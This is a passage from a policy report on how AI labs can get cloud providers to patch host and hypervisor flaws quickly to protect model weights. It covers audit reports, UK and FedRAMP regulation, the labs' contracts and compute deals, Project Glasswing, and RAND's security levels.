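
Most customers rely instead on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the provider's description of its security controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the controls' design on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or 12 months.

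If the provider has a policy of fixing critical flaws within 30 days, the auditor can check a sample of past fixes against it. The auditor does not normally decide whether 30 days is fast enough. The audit report usually reaches customers after the period it covers, and it does not list the hypervisor version on each host. It is useful evidence that the provider has a patching process and that staff follow it, but a customer could not have used it in July 2026 to determine whether a particular host was safe from Januscape. EU rules forbid banks to rely only on such reports over time for critical functions.

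### Britain's four designated clouds

The UK's critical third parties regime began in January 2025, but no provider was designated under it for 18 months. In October 2025 a large cloud outage disrupted many financial firms, and the following January a parliamentary committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury designated the UK or European subsidiaries of four companies from 13 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. None of the four is primarily an AI lab or a specialist GPU cloud.

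The Bank of England and two other regulators can now make these companies test how they would cope with a crisis, assess their own resilience, and report serious incidents to regulators and affected firms. They can also order a review by an outside expert, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The companies must manage their technology and cyber risks, but the rules set no deadline for patching a host. A flaw that a provider fixes before anyone exploits it would probably not count as an incident, so financial firms might never hear of it.

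Designating a provider does not relieve a bank of any of its own duties, so the bank's right to inspect the provider still comes from its contract. Regulators can publicly censure a provider and restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but the law does not let them impose fines. A ban would hurt the banks as well as the provider, so regulators are unlikely to use it over one late patch. Providers submit their self-assessments to the regulators, and the first were due about three months after designation. There is little public evidence yet of what the regime has changed.

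British regulators mainly want to prevent disruption to the financial system, which may not always favour faster patching. A provider that has to explain to a central bank why each serious interruption happened might hesitate to carry out emergency reboots like OVHcloud's.

### One schedule for everyone

Providers have a good argument against separate patching deadlines for each customer. Customers on a shared host use the same hypervisor, so the provider cannot patch it for one customer and not the others. A customer with the right to be patched first would also be the one to run into any faults in the patch, as some AWS customers did with Intel's microcode in January 2018.

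The provider then judges whether its own schedule was fast enough, which is a weakness. FedRAMP sets common deadlines, but the provider decides how serious each flaw is and therefore which deadline applies. Lunato and Hughes, writing for a company that sells services to federal cloud providers, consider the new rules an improvement but object that a provider can still set the impact rating arbitrarily.

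FedRAMP replies that providers who underrate flaws are more likely to suffer an attack, and that reckless or deliberate misrating will count against their certification. These deterrents are weaker for hypervisors, because an escape that only reads memory may leave no sign that the rating was wrong. FedRAMP could keep a single schedule but limit providers' discretion, for instance by treating every working guest-to-host escape on a shared host as N5 unless an independent assessor agrees to a lower rating.

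### Would a government region help an AI lab?

Some providers run separate regions for government work, including AWS GovCloud and Azure Government. A lab that qualifies to use one would share hardware with fewer unknown customers, since the provider restricts who can open an account. This would mainly help the lab's shared login servers and small inference jobs.

A lab should not expect much faster patching. FedRAMP's deadlines apply to the services it certifies, including some in ordinary commercial regions such as AWS's in the eastern and western United States. A lab may therefore already be renting hosts covered by the same rules, though possibly in a class with longer deadlines. Class C allows four days for an N5 flaw that attackers cannot reach from the internet, compared with one day in Class D. Before paying more, a lab would need to know which class covers the exact machine type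 it wants and whether the region has enough GPUs.

Renting there would not by itself give the lab an agency's right to the monthly reports. If the lab sold its model to the government as a certified cloud service, it would take on a provider's duties and have to report flaws in its service, including any it could not fix because they were in the rented hosts.

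## What AI labs can learn from, and ask of, their cloud providers

When an AI lab questions a cloud provider, it can rely only on its contract and its value as a customer, without the legal backing that banks and federal agencies have. Anthropic is a very valuable customer, having promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion in total. These figures are public because Anthropic had to file them before its public share sale, which closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Most of what the contracts require on patching is still secret.

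### Where Anthropic's models run

*Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the latest total for Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, most of which are for computing. The table shows its deals with the three hyperscalers and SpaceX. The details of the hyperscaler deals come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

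| Provider | Size | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it has not delivered |
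| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | 90 days' notice, under the terms of May 2026 |

The SpaceX total comes from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and covers a series of deals made between May and October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the 90-day right, which SpaceX also has, in an earlier, smaller version of the deal. That right may not apply to the later deals.

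Anthropic also rents from much younger companies. Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, describes a reported $45 billion deal with Nscale, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, describes a six-year deal with Volta. According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, demand for Anthropic's products took the company by surprise and it "scrambled" for capacity. A lab in a hurry has little time to examine how a new supplier patches its hosts, and a week-old company has no patching record. The supplier might also be missing from the embargo lists, as DigitalOcean was in 2018. Before signing, a lab could at least ask a new provider which lists it is on.

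### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also spreads its work across several providers. In March 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, named Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, as its sources of computing. By that September OpenAI had agreed to pay CoreWeave up to about $22.4 billion, and CoreWeave (2025) said OpenAI would use the newest part of the deal to train its most advanced models. Later that autumn OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services and signed a $38 billion deal with AWS.

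Google DeepMind's parent company owns the cloud, so Google can decide for itself how soon to patch the servers that train DeepMind's models. It could also tell DeepMind's security staff about an embargoed flaw without involving another company, if the embargo's terms allowed it. DeepMind still depends on a team it does not run, and Google still waits for Intel and AMD to supply microcode. But a dispute about priorities at Google would go to an executive who oversees both teams, while Anthropic would have to rely on a contract.

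### Investors, suppliers and rivals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $5 billion from Amazon in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones. The investment gives Amazon a financial reason to keep Anthropic's weights safe, but Anthropic gets no say in how Amazon runs its hosts. The investors also have little formal say in Anthropic, whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

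By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 contract with CoreWeave gave the lab a stake in the provider worth about $350 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloud Provider CoreWeave Inks $11.9 Billion Contract With OpenAI* (2025). CoreWeave was hoping for a valuation above $35 billion, so the stake was about 1% of the company, far too little to control its maintenance schedule.

The hyperscalers also compete with the labs. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its suppliers could put their own computing needs first and "gain insight" into its business. That makes it awkward to ask for special treatment, because a lab that wants certain hosts patched first has to tell a competitor which hosts matter most. It could avoid this by asking for the same patching deadline on every host it rents.

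### Sites built for one lab

Anthropic is also moving some of its work to sites it does not share. Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, custom built with the company Fluidstack. In August 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investors Macquarie and GIC would fund and own further American sites and charge Anthropic rent. Anthropic calls its wider plan Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that partners will provide the land and power and manage the buildings, and that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years.

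Even the chips may belong to someone else. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported debt deal of about $36 billion, in which a company set up for the purpose would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. One server could then involve a landlord, a building manager, a chip owner, a chip maker and the lab. The public descriptions of these deals do not specify who is responsible for installing new firmware on it.

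A site with one tenant removes the risk of an attack from another customer's virtual machine, and it may not need a hypervisor. The lab could also choose when to reboot. But if Anthropic took over the host software, it would also take on the provider's job of watching for kernel fixes, testing them and rolling them out across many thousands of servers, which OVHcloud and DigitalOcean found hard even after years of practice.

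Owning or leasing hardware might get a lab earlier warnings, like the one AMD gave DigitalOcean about Safe RET. Anthropic is now a large AMD customer itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026), so it has a better claim to a place on AMD's notification list than a lab that only rents AMD servers through a cloud.

### What the standard contracts promise

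Most customers accept a provider's standard agreement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each promise reasonable security in theirs, but none commits to patching a host within a set number of days.

| Question | Usual standard term |
|---|---|
| Is there a patching deadline? | No |
| Must the provider give notice? | Yes, of a breach involving the customer's data, but not of a flaw |
| Can the customer audit the host? | Mainly through independent reports, such as SOC 2 |
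| How much can the customer recover? | Roughly the last 12 months' fees, and no lost profits |
| What is the usual remedy? | Credit towards future bills when the service is down |

The credits give providers the wrong incentive. A provider might owe the customer a credit for rebooting a host in an emergency, depending on how its terms treat maintenance, but it owes nothing for leaving the host running and vulnerable for a month.

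A liability cap of 12 months' fees would be worth more to Anthropic than to most customers, because its minimum payments to Amazon average $11 billion a year. But the main loss from stolen weights would be future profit, which the standard terms exclude. Anthropic would also have to show that the thief came through the host, which could be hard.

Labs this large negotiate their own terms, most of which are unpublished. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that Google and Amazon report their deals with Anthropic only as part of larger totals in their filings. CoreWeave has published redacted versions of its contracts with OpenAI and Meta. It says the redacted parts of the OpenAI contract are immaterial to investors and are information it normally keeps private. A patching deadline could easily fit that description. The Meta contract includes an exhibit of security standards,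 where such a deadline would naturally belong.

### Channels of information

A lab has several ways to learn about a host flaw, and they differ a good deal in usefulness.

| Channel | Timing | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Public security bulletin | Poor: usually on disclosure day or later | Fair: identifies the flaw, but often not when the provider finished |
| Maintenance notice | Good for planning: a day to three months ahead | Poor: does not identify the fix |
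| Attestation, where available | Good: shows a new version once it is running | Good for the processor, none for the hypervisor |
| Confidential briefing | Depends on the provider and any embargo | Potentially good, but hard for the lab to check |
| Embargo membership | Best: about two weeks for Xen flaws | Best: the flaw and usually the patch |

Before a fix is released, a lab can learn what is wrong only from an embargo list or a briefing from its provider. A lab that only rents machines will seldom qualify for an embargo list, and a provider bound by someone else's embargo may be free to say very little in a briefing.

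When a provider finds a flaw in its own private software, such as Amazon's Nitro hypervisor or Google's device program, no outside embargo stops it from telling customers. Its reasons for keeping quiet are the risk of a leak and the embarrassment. A lab could reasonably ask for a confidential account of these flaws once the provider has fixed them, including how long they had been there.

Briefings after a fix are also the easiest to get, because secrecy no longer protects anyone. The lab would want to know when the provider got a working patch, when it patched the last host the lab was using, and whether it has looked for signs of an attack. FedRAMP's new reports will give federal agencies several of the dates, so the large providers will soon have to collect them. Sharing them with a customer that spends billions would take little extra work.

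### Spending power, before and after signing

Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19% of the future business AWS had under contract at the end of September. Few customers have ever been so important to a cloud provider. But a lab has the most influence before it signs. Anthropic can now leave Amazon only over a material breach, and slow patching qualifies only if the contract defines it that way.

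Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A future contract could give the lab some influence over patching by counting a server as delivered only if its firmware and hypervisor were up to date. The provider would then lose revenue if it handed over servers with outdated software. This term would not cover flaws found after delivery, so the lab would also need a deadline for patching those and a penalty for missing it.

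The providers' argument for a single patching schedule mostly does not apply when a lab has whole hosts or whole buildings to itself, because the provider can patch those on a separate schedule without affecting other customers. Reserving hosts therefore lets a lab ask for terms that would be impractical on a shared server, as well as keeping other customers off its hardware.

The lab has to want fast patching too. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. An emergency reboot that interrupts Claude for an hour annoys those customers immediately, while an unpatched host usually harms nobody. A lab under that pressure may be tempted to negotiate for fewer interruptions before faster fixes.

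### Can a lab credibly threaten to leave?

Anthropic is technically better prepared than all but a few customers to move its work between cloud providers. It has spent years on software that assigns jobs to different clouds and to four families of chip, from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD.

Money and supply are bigger obstacles. If Anthropic moved all its work out of Amazon for a year, it would still owe Amazon about $11 billion on average, and it would also have to pay another provider for replacement capacity. Buying capacity at short notice can turn a lab's profit into a loss, as Rijo (2026) shows in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Replacement capacity might also be unavailable. Sean reports that some of the GPU capacity Microsoft rents from other companies is arriving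 late.

Even the 90-day exit from SpaceX, if it still applies, is too slow to help with a single flaw, since DigitalOcean and OVHcloud both dealt with Januscape in under a month. An exit right like this is a remedy for a provider that is repeatedly late. The provider can use it too, so one with other buyers waiting could respond to a demanding customer by giving notice.

At present, a lab therefore cannot very credibly threaten to leave a hyperscaler over slow patching, but a threat to rearrange its work is more believable. Anthropic could spend the same amount with each provider but keep its weights and login servers with the one that patches fastest, and give the others jobs such as preparing data. The machines that hold credentials are easy to move because they are few and do not need scarce GPUs. This would protect the lab, though it might not worry the provider much, since its revenue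 would stay the same.

Adding a cloud provider strengthens a lab's bargaining position but may weaken its security, because every provider that serves a model needs a copy of the weights and a thief has to steal only one. For example, if four providers took 3, 8, 11 and 25 days to fix a flaw, a lab with its weights at all four would stay exposed for 25 days.

### Project Glasswing

A lab with a strong model can also help its providers find flaws. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The launch partners included AWS, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation, and Broadcom, which owns VMware. Together, they make or maintain much of the software that rented AI servers run on.

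Anthropic's early account of the model's findings included one directly relevant flaw, in a virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs a guest. The flaw let a guest write outside its own memory and into the monitor's, even though the monitor was written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. The model could not turn the flaw into a working escape. Anthropic withheld the product's name because the developers had not yet fixed the flaw.

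It is hard to tell how much the programme has improved the big clouds' hosts, because a provider could fix whatever the model found without publishing it. The KVM escapes that researchers published from June onwards show that many flaws remained after the programme's first months, which is unsurprising in so much code.

Supplying the model has an advantage over a contract term as a way to influence the provider, because the provider wants the model. It can also reduce the number of flaws, while a deadline only shortens the time they go unfixed. But supplying the model does not by itself tell the lab what the provider found or how quickly it acted. Anthropic could ask for that information in return for access, for instance as a yearly count of serious host flaws and how long each took to fix.

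### RAND's security levels

How fast a lab needs its hosts patched depends on which attackers it is trying to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the attacks described earlier.

| Level | Attacker | Host attack to plan for |
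|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | None likely |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Published attacks on hosts left unpatched for months |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Published attacks within days, and dishonest provider staff |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading states | Escapes that nobody has reported |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Tampering with hardware, or pressure on the provider |

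Fast patching is most valuable at SL3, the middle of this scale, where the attacker is likely to be using a flaw that others have published. It is still necessary at SL4 and SL5, but it can't fix a flaw the provider doesn't know about. A lab at those levels therefore has to assume that an attacker will sometimes control the host, and has to limit what the attacker can take.

RAND advises labs to keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is difficult to combine with renting from half a dozen providers. It also recommends confidential computing, the technology behind confidential VMs. For SL5, the highest security level, it adds isolated networks and strict physical limits on how much data can leave them, so that a thief who reached the weights could not quickly send them out. A lab cannot install such limits in a provider's ordinary data centre. The SL5 Task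 Force, a later effort, has been working out what SL5 would require in practice. Because data centres take years to build, a lab would have to design for many of these requirements long before it needed them. Anthropic could do this at its custom sites, although in 2025 it described their design as focused on efficiency.

### The labs' own rules

The labs' safety frameworks deal with cloud hosts only in general terms. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework ties its recommended protection to RAND's levels, rising to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how a model would stay protected in a partner's environment. The security standard Anthropic applied to its strongest models that year was not designed to stop the most capable states. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the kinds of controls OpenAI expects, including independent audits.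 None of the three sets a deadline for cloud providers to patch a host.

OpenAI comes closest in its rules for suppliers. Its *supplier security measures* require suppliers to verify their workers' identities and let OpenAI run its own checks on them. Its *professional services security measures* also require subcontractors to install fixes "within timeframes appropriate to the severity of the vulnerability". The clause sets no number of days, so OpenAI and a subcontractor could disagree about whether a month was appropriate. These rules are for firms that do work for OpenAI, and a provider as large as Microsoft may well have negotiated different ones.

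A lab that wants firm patch deadlines could copy FedRAMP's new ones into its next cloud contract, changing "should" to "must" and adding a right to see the patch dates. The largest cloud providers are already preparing to meet FedRAMP's deadlines for federal customers.
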